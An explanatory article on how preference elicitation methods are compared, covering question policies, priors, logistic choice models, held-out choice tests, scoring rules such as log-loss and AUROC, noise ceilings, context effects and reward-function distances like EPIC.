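# Benchmarks and metrics for comparing preference elicitation methods

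## What does it mean to compare preference elicitation methods?

Preference elicitation means getting the information about a person's preferences that a system needs to choose or recommend on their behalf. The system may be a shopping site, a news app or a tool that supports clinical decisions. It needs this information because people differ in what they want even when everything else about a decision is the same. Many systems watch what people do, but a new user has no history, privacy limits can make a history unavailable, and what someone wants tonight may depend on mood or company. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) gives these as the reasons for a recommender to ask questions directly.

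Researchers have many ways to ask people what they want, and they keep proposing new ones. Comparing these methods means measuring how well each one captures people's preferences and how much of their time and effort it takes.

### One reader, four ways of asking

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news service that has to learn which articles a particular reader would like. The reader, here called Pat, likes science, especially AI and outer space. She also plays tennis and reads about it, but finance bores her.

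The service could ask Pat to describe her tastes in a paragraph. In the example, she writes about science and finance but doesn't mention tennis.

The service could instead show Pat real headlines and let her give each one a thumbs up or down. She turns down a Wall Street Journal story on stocks and a CBS Sports story on college players, and accepts a Tennis.com match report. The service now has evidence about her interest in tennis but none about her interest in science.

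Or a language model could ask her open questions, such as which topics she likes and dislikes, what her hobbies are and whether she reads about them, and where she gets her news. She would mention tennis when asked about her hobbies, and her subscription to Scientific American when asked about her news.

The remaining option is pairwise comparison, where Pat picks one of two articles. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called OPEN that uses this method. A language model first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. OPEN then describes two imaginary articles by two features each and asks which the reader would prefer. Pat might have to choose between an article about science and politics and one about sport and celebrities. A single choice reveals little about her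 preferences, but it is unambiguous and easy to record.

Suppose the service must guess whether Pat wants an ESPN story about Serena Williams's serve. Her labels or her answers to the open questions would give it good grounds to guess yes, but her paragraph alone would not. Li and colleagues use this example to explain their own method, in which a language model asks the questions, so it isn't evidence about which approach works best. They tested that in experiments with 388 people.

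They also sort the approaches in two ways. A method is interactive if later questions depend on earlier answers, and passive if the person supplies everything at once. It is example-based if the person labels cases, and free-form if the person can say anything. Pat's paragraph is passive and free-form. A fixed batch of headlines is passive and example-based, but becomes interactive if the service picks each headline based on her earlier labels. Open questions from a language model are interactive and free-form.

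### The parts of an elicitation method

An elicitation method is the whole procedure that turns a person's answers into a model of their preferences. It has four parts, and two methods can differ in any of them.

The *question policy* is the rule or model that decides what to ask next. It can be as simple as a random draw. For every possible comparison, OPEN calculates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the reader, averaged over the answers she might give, and asks the comparison with the largest expected reduction. (Choosing two features out of ten gives 45 possible descriptions, and so 990 pairs.) *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) instead scores a question by whether the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to justify asking. The two standards can favor different questions. Pat's view of opera reviews may be very uncertain,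 but it isn't worth asking about if the service carries none. Boutilier also found a problem with policies that look only one question ahead. If no single answer could change the decision but two together could, such a policy never asks the first question.

Montazeralghaem and colleagues also want questions to go from broad to specific, starting with film genres and narrowing to directors. To get this order, they take a finished profile of a person, delete facts from it one at a time starting with the most specific, and train a language model to ask for whatever is missing.

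The *answer format*, which is separate from the question's topic, fixes what the person may say in reply. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), for instance, one of the language models under test is instructed to ask one clear question per turn and to offer discrete levels, such as a scale from 1 to 5, but it chooses the topic itself. Other formats include yes or no, a slider, a free-text reply, a bid, and a ranking. A full ranking of seven items, as in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), shows which item the person prefers in each of the 21 pairs. Boutilier uses the standard gamble, in which the person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes.

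The format that scores best can depend on the test. *Simple Surveys* (2019) compared yes-or-no questions, rating scales, sliders and pairwise comparisons with paid online participants. Pairwise comparisons did very well at predicting one person's other comparisons but worst at predicting those of the group as a whole. Yes-or-no questions showed roughly the opposite pattern.

The *prior* is what the method assumes about a person before they answer any questions. It may come from the choices of earlier users, or it may be deliberately blank. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) get the prior from a language model. For a survey of Swiss travellers, they describe a traveller to the model, ask how many francs this person would pay to save an hour, and convert the reply into a starting guess about the traveller's preferences. Across seven datasets, this raised accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage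 points over a blank prior, before the learner had seen any of the person's choices. If we looked only at a method's final accuracy, we might credit gains of that size to its questions. The *no-questions baseline*, which is the method's score when it relies on its prior alone, guards against this mistake.

The *predictor* uses the answers to predict what the person would choose. Handa and colleagues show how to separate its contribution from that of the question policy. They took the questions OPEN had asked and people's replies, then made predictions from them with both OPEN's statistical model and GPT-4, which read the transcript. The statistical model did better. They then kept the statistical model and changed the source of the comparisons, and OPEN's comparisons worked better than those GPT-4 generated. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the size of these gaps may well have changed, but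 the design still works.

In Li and colleagues' system, GPT-4 both asks the questions and makes the predictions. It also starts with a prior, because it has learned a good deal from its training about what readers tend to like. Nobody wrote that prior down, and the only way to see its effect is to ask GPT-4 for predictions before the conversation starts.

### Utility and the logistic choice rule

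Most of these methods need a way to infer something about a person from their answers. They usually use a *utility function*, which gives every option a number, higher for options the person likes better. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the strict version for choices about who should receive a donated kidney. In this version, a participant prefers patient A to patient B exactly when u(A), the utility of A, is greater than u(B). The number summarises whatever the participant thinks relevant, which need not be self-interest or even the good of the patients.

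Taken strictly, this rule implies that people never waver. They do, mostly between options they like about equally. The logistic choice rule allows for that by making the choice a matter of probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(A) − u(B))))

Here b is a positive number that controls how closely choices follow utilities. If b = 1 and A's utility is 1 higher than B's, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 0.73. That probability is 0.88 when the difference is 2 and 0.50 when there is no difference. The rule approaches the strict version as b grows, and a coin flip as b approaches zero.

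The probabilities depend only on the product of b and the difference in utility, so doubling every utility and halving b leaves them unchanged. A utility of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and raw utilities from two methods can't be compared directly. This is why Arcanjo and colleagues ask their language model about francs per hour, a scale on which a number has a meaning.

Handa and colleagues call this rule the Bradley–Terry model. Arcanjo and colleagues use the version for three or more options, the multinomial logit, in which each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Both papers also assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, with one weight for science, for example, and another for length. The predictor then has to learn only the weights.

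For example, suppose the service assigns equal probability to Pat valuing tennis articles 1 unit above AI articles and 1 unit below, with b = 1. It then predicts a 0.50 probability that she will pick a given tennis article over an AI article. If she picks the tennis article, the probability that she values tennis more rises to 0.73 by Bayes' rule. The prediction for the next such pair is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.61, an increase of 11 percentage points. A second pick of tennis would raise it further.

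Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the rule beyond questionnaires. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so Jeon and colleagues treat the act as a choice between those two options and apply the same formula. They do the same with spoken instructions and with a push on the robot's arm. This helps in comparing methods, because very different kinds of answer can be analysed in the same way. But as they acknowledge, the system often cannot observe which options a person had in mind. If it infers them wrongly, it may draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible act.

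### Cost and mismatch

What should a good method achieve? Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in the first version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, answer with a single formula. Let f stand for the person's true preferences, s for everything the person tells the system, and f̂(s) for the model the system builds from it. A good method makes the following quantity small, on average over people:

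α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

C is the effort of answering, for example the number of words typed. A is the average gap between the person's judgements and the model's over a set of test cases. If the judgements are yes or no, A is the share of cases on which they differ. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

The formula's second term, A, is more safely called "mismatch" than "human-predictor alignment", the name used in the 2023 text. That text describes A as the extent to which the model's choices agree with the person's, but lower scores are better, so under that description disagreement would improve the score. The 2025 version partly fixes this by subtracting cost from alignment in its verbal statement and describing A as a distance, though α and β swap roles between the two formulas.

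Boutilier's earlier model has a similar structure. The system weighs the burden of each question, including mental effort and time, against the quality of its final decision. Boutilier measures that quality by the decision's utility, whereas Li and colleagues count wrong predictions.

Experiments can't determine α and β, because choosing them requires a value judgement. Suppose one method takes five minutes of Pat's time and misjudges 2 of 16 test articles, while another takes one minute and misjudges 4. With β = 1, the slower method scores 5α + 0.125 and the faster one scores α + 0.25, where lower is better. At α = 0.01 per minute, the slower method wins with 0.175 against 0.26. At α = 0.05, the faster method wins with 0.30 against 0.375. Choosing between them means deciding whether one fewer misjudged article is worth two minutes of Pat's time, and the answer may differ for news articles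 and kidneys. Averaging the scores involves another value judgement, because a method can score well overall and still serve people with unusual tastes badly.

In their own experiments, Li and colleagues give every participant up to five minutes and compare the resulting predictions. This lets them avoid picking weights and deciding how much a minute should count, but their results don't cover methods that need two minutes or twenty.

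### What stands in for the preference

A deeper problem with the formula is that it contains f, the person's true preferences, which nobody can observe. Pat's answers are evidence about f, but the method uses them as input, so they cannot also be used to check its output. There may not even be a settled f if people form some of their preferences while answering, which psychologists call constructed preference. Every benchmark therefore replaces f with something observable.

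Comparisons often test how well each method predicts a person's later choices. After the questions end, the same person judges new cases, and the predictor guesses those judgements, which are called *held-out choices*. Li and colleagues use 16 articles in their news test, and Handa and colleagues use 15 pairs of New York Times articles. Arcanjo and colleagues hold back three of each person's recorded choices at a time. Six of their seven datasets come from surveys with hypothetical options, and the seventh records real trips around London.

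Other researchers specify the preferences themselves. Keswani and colleagues program a utility function, use it to answer the comparisons, and check whether the elicitation method recovers the function or at least reproduces its decisions. A program that answers in a person's place is called a *simulated user*. Montazeralghaem and colleagues use a language model as the simulated user. They give this model a written profile of a film viewer, have a second model question it, and compare the resulting profile with the original.

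A benchmark can also use people's ratings of how satisfied they are with what the system gives them. The 2025 version of Li and colleagues' paper mentions satisfaction with article recommendations as an example of what alignment might mean, but its experiments score predictions.

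## How well do a person's answers predict choices they have not yet made?

Held-out choices let researchers test an elicitation method without any access to a person's true preferences.

### The steps of a held-out test

First, the researcher uses the method to question a person, here called Pat, up to a fixed limit such as five minutes or ten questions. The researcher then freezes the predictor built from Pat's answers, so that nothing she does afterwards can change it. Next, Pat judges some articles that did not appear in the questioning. Finally, the researcher scores the predictor's forecasts against her judgements, repeats the procedure with other people and averages the scores.

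The articles have to be new because a predictor that only stored Pat's earlier labels could reproduce all of them and still be unable to predict her choice on the next article. The predictor has to stay frozen during the test because each test choice is also information about Pat. If it were updated after she accepted the first tennis article, it would do better on the second, and its score would overstate how much it had learned from the questions. The choices have to be Pat's own because a method can predict the average reader well without having learned anything about her.

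People overestimate how much of what matters they have told a system, so asking them whether they have covered everything would be simpler but unreliable. Li and colleagues had some participants describe their reading tastes in a paragraph and rate how well it covered those tastes on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.3, but it fell to 3.9 after the same people had labelled the test articles.

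Researchers can also run the test on existing data, without taking up any participant's time. Arcanjo and colleagues hold back three of each person's recorded choices, reveal the others to the predictor one at a time, and score its forecasts of the three after each reveal. They do this for 100 people drawn at random from each dataset, and for five different shuffles of each person's choices. The resulting curve shows how fast the predictions improve. But the questions are limited to those in the original survey, so this design can't test a method that writes its own questions.

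### Validation studies in market research

Market researchers ran held-out tests long before language models existed. In conjoint analysis, one of their main tools, people evaluate products that differ in several attributes, and the researcher estimates how much each attribute contributes to their preferences. To validate these estimates, the researcher checks whether they predict a few choices set aside for testing.

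*The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (Huber, Wittink and colleagues, 1993) compared several procedures in a large national study. In full-profile conjoint, respondents evaluate complete product descriptions. In a self-explicated task, they rate the attributes directly, for example by stating how much price matters to them. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA) uses self-explicated ratings as a prior, then adds comparisons between pairs of products.

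The study scored each procedure in two ways. The hit rate is the share of individual choices that the model predicts correctly. The other measure, which was new at the time, is the average error in predicting what share of respondents would choose each product. A model can have the worst possible score on one measure and a perfect score on the other. Suppose half of 100 shoppers buy brand A and half buy brand B. A model that gets every shopper wrong has a hit rate of 0% but predicts both shares perfectly. A model that predicts brand A for everybody has a hit rate of 50% but misses each share by 50 percentage points. The first model would be good enough for a manufacturer planning production, but not for a system that chooses on Pat's behalf.

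Models that combined several kinds of task consistently predicted better than models built on one. ACA beat full-profile conjoint when respondents had done no warm-up tasks, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers combined ACA's self-explicated prior with the full-profile answers. The most accurate model used direct ratings, pairs and full profiles. Huber and colleagues take this to mean that each task captures a different aspect of how people choose. Other market researchers have sometimes found that direct ratings alone predicted about as well as a combination.

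Full-profile conjoint also predicted significantly better when respondents did it after the other tasks than when they did it first. In any experiment where the same people try several methods, a method's score may therefore depend partly on the order of the tasks.

In an ordinary conjoint survey, respondents can choose an expensive product without having to pay for it. *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, Grewal and Liechty, 2005) compared these hypothetical questions with incentive-aligned ones, which hold participants to their decisions. In its second study, which used snacks, the out-of-sample hit rate for the top two choices was 36% with incentive-aligned questions and 16% with hypothetical ones. How good 36% is depends on the number of options, since it would be worse than guessing between two snacks but quite good among ten. Still, a 20-point difference is a large effect for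 a change in the stakes.

Later studies also found that real stakes improve prediction. *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* describes a method for studies where the researcher has several versions of a product to give away. Each participant's reward depends on the ranking of those versions implied by their answers. Models built from these answers predicted substantially better than models built from hypothetical choices. *Barter Markets for Conjoint Analysis* reports two studies covering three product categories, with one validation task immediately after the questions and another two weeks later. Incentive alignment generally improved prediction. Data from a market in which respondents bartered gave better predictions still, but the market collected much more data from each person and was more taxing.

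Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024) write that incentive alignment and adaptive questioning have each improved forecasts when used alone. Their paper, *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, studies the two together.

These results also bear on newer benchmarks. Li and colleagues, for instance, asked participants whether they would like to read an article but didn't require them to read it, so their scores measure how well answers predict other answers. The snack study is a reason to expect different scores if the same methods were used to predict what people actually click on or buy.

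### Accuracy, AUROC, p(correct) and log-loss

Most predictors produce a probability for each possible answer, and there are several ways to turn these probabilities into a score.

*Accuracy* is the share of test choices for which the predictor gave its highest probability to the option the person chose. For a yes-or-no question, this means the predictor gave the person's answer a probability above 0.5. Market researchers call accuracy the hit rate.

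*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the predictor orders the test items. If we pick at random one article that Pat accepted and one that she rejected, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the accepted article the higher chance of a yes, with ties counting as half. Random ordering scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Only the order matters, so halving every probability would leave AUROC unchanged.

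*p(correct)* is the probability the predictor assigned to the answer the person chose. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to yes, its p(correct) is 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no. Researchers average p(correct) over the test items.

*Log-loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better. A predictor that is certain and right every time scores 0, and one that always answers 50–50 scores 0.69. If the person makes even one choice that the predictor gave a probability of zero, the log-loss is infinite.

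Suppose Pat accepts two test articles and rejects two others. Predictor A gives her actual answer a probability of 0.6 each time. Predictor B gives it 0.95 on three articles and 0.4 on the fourth, which she rejected.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answers | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.4 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean p(correct) | 0.60 | 0.81 |
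| Log-loss | 0.51 | 0.27 |

A has higher accuracy, B has higher mean p(correct) and lower log-loss, and their AUROC is equal. Accuracy counts B's 0.4 as a complete miss and A's four predictions as fully correct, though they are only slightly better than a coin flip. AUROC is equal because both predictors rank the two accepted articles above the two rejected ones.

The right score depends on what the system will do with the predictions. If the news service shows Pat every article with a probability above 0.5, accuracy measures its performance well. AUROC is a better measure if the service ranks articles and shows only the top few. If the service acts alone when it is confident and checks with Pat when it isn't, the probabilities themselves have to be right, and only log-loss tests that properly.

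Mean p(correct) looks as if it would test this too, but a predictor can raise it by overstating its confidence. Suppose the true chance that Pat says yes is 0.7, and the predictor reports a probability q. Its average p(correct) is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Suppose a person will choose option A over option B with probability 0.7, and a method predicts A with probability q. If the method's score is the probability it gave to the option the person chose, its average score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which rises steadily with q. An honest report of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while a report of 1.0 scores 0.70. The average log-loss, where lower is better, is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). It is smallest when q is 0.7, where it equals 0.61. It is 0.93 when q is 0.95 and grows without limit as q approaches 1. Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities give the best expected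 result.

Overconfidence can even reverse the ranking of two predictors. If both predictors in the table rounded every probability to 0 or 1, their mean p(correct) would equal their accuracy. A's would rise from 0.60 to 1.00 and B's would fall from 0.81 to 0.75, without any new information about Pat.

Language models sometimes give overconfident estimates. When Arcanjo and colleagues had one estimate a plausible range for each of a person's preferences, the ranges would have had to be about 16 times as wide to be useful.

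Their results also show how much the choice of metric can matter with real data. They worked out how many people a researcher would have to survey to get a prior as good as the one their language model supplied. By log-loss, the answer was between about 6 and 40 people, depending on the dataset, but by accuracy it was at most about 6 on all but one dataset. A likely reason is that a better prior can bring many probabilities closer to the truth without changing which option has the highest probability, and such improvements don't affect accuracy.

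### The GATE experiments of 2023

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), in preregistered experiments with 388 participants. The three tasks were saying which news articles one would like to read, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings of characters looked like valid email addresses.

Each participant used one of six methods for up to five minutes. In three of them, GPT-4 wrote the questions, which were concrete cases to judge in one method, yes-or-no questions in another and open-ended questions in the third. In a fourth, participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the other two, participants labelled news articles from a fixed collection of 160,000. One of these methods picked articles at random, and the other sorted them into 15 clusters by content and took one from each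 cluster in turn. Li and colleagues used the labelling methods only for news, because they had no ready-made collections for the other subjects. Each of the 14 resulting combinations of method and subject had 19 to 31 participants.

GPT-4 predicted participants' answers for all six methods. It received everything the participant had written and one test item, then gave the probability of a yes as a number between 0 and 1. In pilot runs, Li and colleagues had asked for a plain yes or no instead, and GPT-4 sometimes gave the same answer to every test item.

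They wanted to reward methods that learn quickly, so they recomputed the predictions from what the participant had written by the end of each minute, plotted the gain in p(correct) over the no-questions baseline against time, and measured the area under the curve. For example, over five minutes, a method that gained 0.10 in the first minute and nothing after that would have an area of 0.45. A method that climbed evenly to 0.14 would have an area of only 0.35, despite its larger gain at the end.

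All three kinds of GPT-4 question improved on the no-questions baseline in every subject. The improvement was statistically significant for all three kinds in news and morals, but for email addresses only when GPT-4 generated concrete cases. GPT-4's questions beat the written paragraph in 6 of 10 settings by final p(correct) and in 7 of 10 by area. (Three kinds of question in three subjects make nine settings, and it isn't clear what the tenth is.) Yes-or-no questions were the most reliable, beating the paragraph in every subject, though the moral test had too few participants to establish significance. For news, GPT-4's questions also did significantly better than labelling articles, and open-ended questions did especially well.

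For email addresses, the written paragraph produced slightly worse predictions than no information at all. This may be chance, but some participants wrote rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". A predictor that applied the rule would have got that item wrong. This is a good reason to test on choices, because checking the model against the written rule would not have revealed the error.

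Li and colleagues also computed AUROC, and GPT-4's questions had a smaller advantage on this metric, particularly the open-ended ones. The methods generally ranked in the same order, but the results varied much more, which made significance harder to establish. They suggest that GPT-4 had trouble giving probabilities that were comparable from one item to the next.

Another possible explanation is that a long conversation made GPT-4 surer of its guesses without making it much better at telling the articles a person wants from those they don't. That would leave AUROC almost unchanged but raise mean p(correct), which goes up with a predictor's confidence as long as it is right more often than not. The researchers chose p(correct) over accuracy to account for uncertainty, since some answers are impossible to guess. Log-loss, computed from the same probabilities, would help show how much of the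 gain was real.

Even at face value, the experiments show only that five minutes of questions from GPT-4 gave it useful information about people, often more than a paragraph they wrote themselves. GPT-4 is long out of date. More recent evidence from Arcanjo and colleagues (2026) concerns only the predictor. They used recorded human choices to compare a language model that predicts a person's next choice from their past ones with a statistical model that starts from a language model's prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Direct prediction by the language model was never significantly more accurate and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. Handa and colleagues had seen the same pattern with GPT-4 two years earlier. The answers people gave in the GATE experiments may therefore have contained more information than the scores reflect.

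### The noise ceiling

No predictor can get every held-out choice right, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach given this inconsistency. Researchers can estimate it by asking each person some of the test questions twice.

Suppose people repeat their first answer on 82% of yes-or-no questions. It is tempting to take 82% as the ceiling, but that is too low. A slip on either occasion is enough to break the agreement between two answers, whereas a predictor only has to match one of them. Assume that each person has a settled preference on every question, and that each answer has the same probability e of being a slip, whichever way the preference goes. Assume also that a slip the first time makes a slip the second time neither more nor less likely. The two answers then agree if both are right or both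 are slips:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.82

The solution is e = 0.1, since 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Even a predictor that identified every preference correctly would match only 90% of the recorded answers. The best possible log-loss is about 0.33, which a predictor would achieve by giving the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 each time.

The accuracy ceiling affects how good a method looks. If the no-questions baseline is 70%, a method with 80% accuracy seems to have closed only a third of the gap to perfect accuracy. But if no method could exceed 90%, it has made half of the achievable improvement.

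The estimated ceiling will be too high if people remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent. Slips are also more common on close calls. If half the questions produced no slips and the other half produced all the disagreement, the same 82% would imply a ceiling of about 88%. A long gap between the two rounds makes memory less of a problem, but it also gives people time to change their minds, and two answers aren't enough for the researcher to tell a change of mind from a slip.

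### How the choice of test items can favor a method

If nearly every reader would accept a test article, the predictor can get it right from its prior, and the questions make no difference. Li and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much participants disagreed about each item. They used entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit when people split evenly. The average was 0.77 bits, about what a 77 to 23 split would produce. This leaves room for personal predictions to help, but always giving the majority's answer would also do fairly well, so a high score alone is weak evidence of how much the questions contributed.

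Test items can also resemble one method's questions more than another's. A method that has people judge concrete cases has an advantage when the test consists of the same task. This is probably why pairwise comparisons in *Simple Surveys* predicted a person's other pairwise comparisons so well. Subject matter can have the same effect. In the GATE news test, participants who labelled articles saw items from an existing news dataset, while Li and colleagues found the test articles by searching popular newspapers and magazines. The labelling methods might have done better if both sets of articles had come from the same dataset. Li and colleagues wrote the moral and email test items by hand. Nothing suggests that they meant to favor their own method, but researchers who write both the questioner's instructions and the test may have the same considerations in mind for each.

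It is safer to draw test items at random from the choices the system will face in use, before anyone has seen how the methods perform. For a news service, this could mean a random sample of next week's articles. It may also be worth reporting results separately for items on which people disagree.

The test also needs to be large enough. With 16 articles and 30 participants per method, each method's accuracy is based on 480 judgements. If those judgements were independent, two methods with a true accuracy of about 75% could still differ by 5 percentage points by chance. The real margin is wider because some people are harder to predict than others, so the judgements aren't independent. Adding articles helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the chance differences between the people assigned to each method.

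### What good predictions can hide

A predictor can get a person's choices right while misidentifying the reason for them. Suppose Pat rejects every Wall Street Journal article she is shown during questioning, and all of them are about finance. One predictor infers that she dislikes finance, and another infers that she dislikes the Wall Street Journal. The two get identical scores as long as the test articles from that paper are also about finance. But when the paper runs a profile of a tennis champion, the second wrongly predicts that she will reject it. Li and colleagues give a subtler example. Someone who enjoys tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve her own serve, and a few labelled articles may not show which.

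Holding out choices at random doesn't reveal such mistakes, because the held-out items contain the same coincidences as the rest. The researcher has to break the coincidence on purpose, for example by adding tennis stories from financial papers to the test.

A similar problem arises when the system will face a different kind of choice from those in the test. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sightseeing trips, to Paris and London, that both include free coffee. Imagine that 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. A travel site then adds the same London trip without the coffee, which hardly anyone should want. Under the logistic choice rule, the new option draws people from the other two trips in proportion to their shares, so the ratio of Paris to London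 with coffee stays at 7 to 3. If 10% chose the trip without coffee, 63% would choose Paris and 27% London with coffee. But suppose that 40% now choose London with coffee. The inferior option has made the similar, better one more attractive, and the rule can't explain this whatever utilities are assigned to the trips.

Psychologists call this a context effect and have observed it both in group averages and within individuals. A predictor that uses the logistic rule could pass a test of only pairs and still predict the wrong choice when the site shows three trips at once.

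De Peuter and colleagues measured how much context effects matter on four sets of human choices. They compared the standard rule with a model in which people estimate utilities imprecisely and compare options attribute by attribute. A version that also let the weight of each attribute depend on the other options did better than the standard rule on all four sets. Its total log-loss was about 6% lower for choices among three hotels, and between 4% and 5% lower for rental properties and for pairs of voting districts. The hotel and property studies had used sets of options designed to provoke context effects. When people chose among six hypothetical cars in a survey without that purpose, the improvement was less than 1%, and a simpler context model did slightly better. Ignoring context effects may therefore worsen predictions only a little on ordinary menus, but much more where a seller has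 arranged the options to produce them.

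## Should a method be scored on the utilities it recovers, the decisions it leads to, or user satisfaction?

Besides testing how well an elicitation method predicts choices, researchers measure how closely it recovers a known utility function, how good the resulting decisions are, and how satisfied people are with what they get. Which method scores better can depend on the measure.

De Peuter and colleagues found such a disagreement in data from people who had judged which of two voting districts was more compact. One of their models learns from the data how the other options change the weight of each attribute, while another builds in a theory of how people compare options. The first predicted held-out choices slightly better, with a total log-loss 2% lower. The researchers then used each model's utilities to rank six sets of districts and compared the results with rankings made by small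 groups of participants. The first model did much worse on this test, with an average rank correlation of 0.29 against 0.62. It had probably learned some habits of choosing that have little to do with what people thought compact. However, six sets is a small sample, and the researchers constrained the models' parameters in the ranking test but not in the prediction test.

### Recovering a known utility function

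When a simulated user answers the questions, the researcher knows the true utilities and can compare the method's estimates with them, a test called parameter recovery. It can expose mistakes that held-out choices miss. For example, a method that wrongly attributes Pat's dislike of finance to the Wall Street Journal will give the newspaper a weight it shouldn't have.

The simplest score is parameter error, the distance between the true and estimated weights. This distance can be misleading because utilities have no natural scale. Suppose Pat's true weights on science and sport are 2 and 1. One method estimates 4 and 2, and another estimates 1 and 2. The second estimate has the smaller error, 1.41 compared with 2.24, but it wrongly gives sport more weight than science. The first estimate still ranks every set of articles correctly.

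Dividing each pair of weights by its sum solves the problem in this example, and the errors become 0 and 0.47. De Peuter and colleagues also use weights that sum to one in two of their simulated design tasks. This correction discards the overall size of the weights, which under the logistic rule reflects how consistently Pat chooses, so log-loss is worth reporting too. Estimates in francs per hour, like Arcanjo and colleagues', don't need this correction.

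Rank correlation avoids the scale problem by using only the order of the options. Kendall's tau, the version used for the voting districts, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Its weakness is that it counts every pair equally, however much or little the two options differ in utility.

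Suppose five articles have true utilities of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for Pat. One method's only error is to swap the utilities of the top two articles. Another's is to swap those of the bottom two. Both put 9 of the 10 pairs in the right order. But if the service shows Pat only the article with the highest estimated utility, the first method gives her an article worth 4 instead of 10, a regret of 6. The second gives her the best article, so its regret is 0.

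A score that uses the sizes of the utilities can distinguish the two. One such score is the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation between true and estimated utilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change when all the estimates are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added to them.

| | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
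| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pearson distance | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Regret | 6 | 0 |

The second method's mistake would still matter if the three best articles became unavailable. It would then pick the wrong one of the remaining two, and its regret would be 1. A regret of 0 on one menu doesn't guarantee good decisions on another, which is the main reason to look at the utilities as well.

### EPIC and STARC

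Comparing utilities is harder when a system has to act over many steps. A robot that tidies Pat's kitchen needs a *reward function*, which assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step, where s is the state before the step, a is the action and s′ is the state afterwards. The robot looks for a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each state, that earns the largest total reward. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is below 1.

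The obvious test of a learned reward function, training a robot on it and seeing how well the robot does, can mislead in both directions, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A good reward function fails if the training goes badly, and a bad one can pass if the test environment doesn't expose its mistakes. For example, if a person prefers A to B to C and the system learns the order A, C, B, it behaves perfectly until A is unavailable, and then it chooses C, the worst outcome.

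Comparing the reward functions directly avoids both problems, but very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy, and neither does *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a long run the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which the robot's actions can't affect. For example, shaping can turn a reward for reaching the sink into a series of small rewards for getting closer to it.

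Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to remove these differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets are randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over the draws. If shaping raises Φ(s), the reward for the step goes down, but the average of −R(s, A, S′) goes up by the same amount. The other terms cancel Φ(s′) and any constant in the same way. EPIC is the Pearson distance between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps.

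In one test, a point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. A program with access to the true reward supplied the training data. A reward function learned from comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward. Policies trained on it scored −5.6 on the true reward, close to the −5.2 achieved by training on the true reward itself. Two reward functions learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored −27 and −31.

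The measured distance depends heavily on which steps are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches this spot, so on steps collected that way, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.02, lower than that of any learned function. Policies trained on Mirage nevertheless scored −30. Adding steps from an expert, who gets past the wall, raised the distance to 0.40. A questionnaire benchmark has the same weakness if its test articles leave out a subject on which the method is badly wrong.

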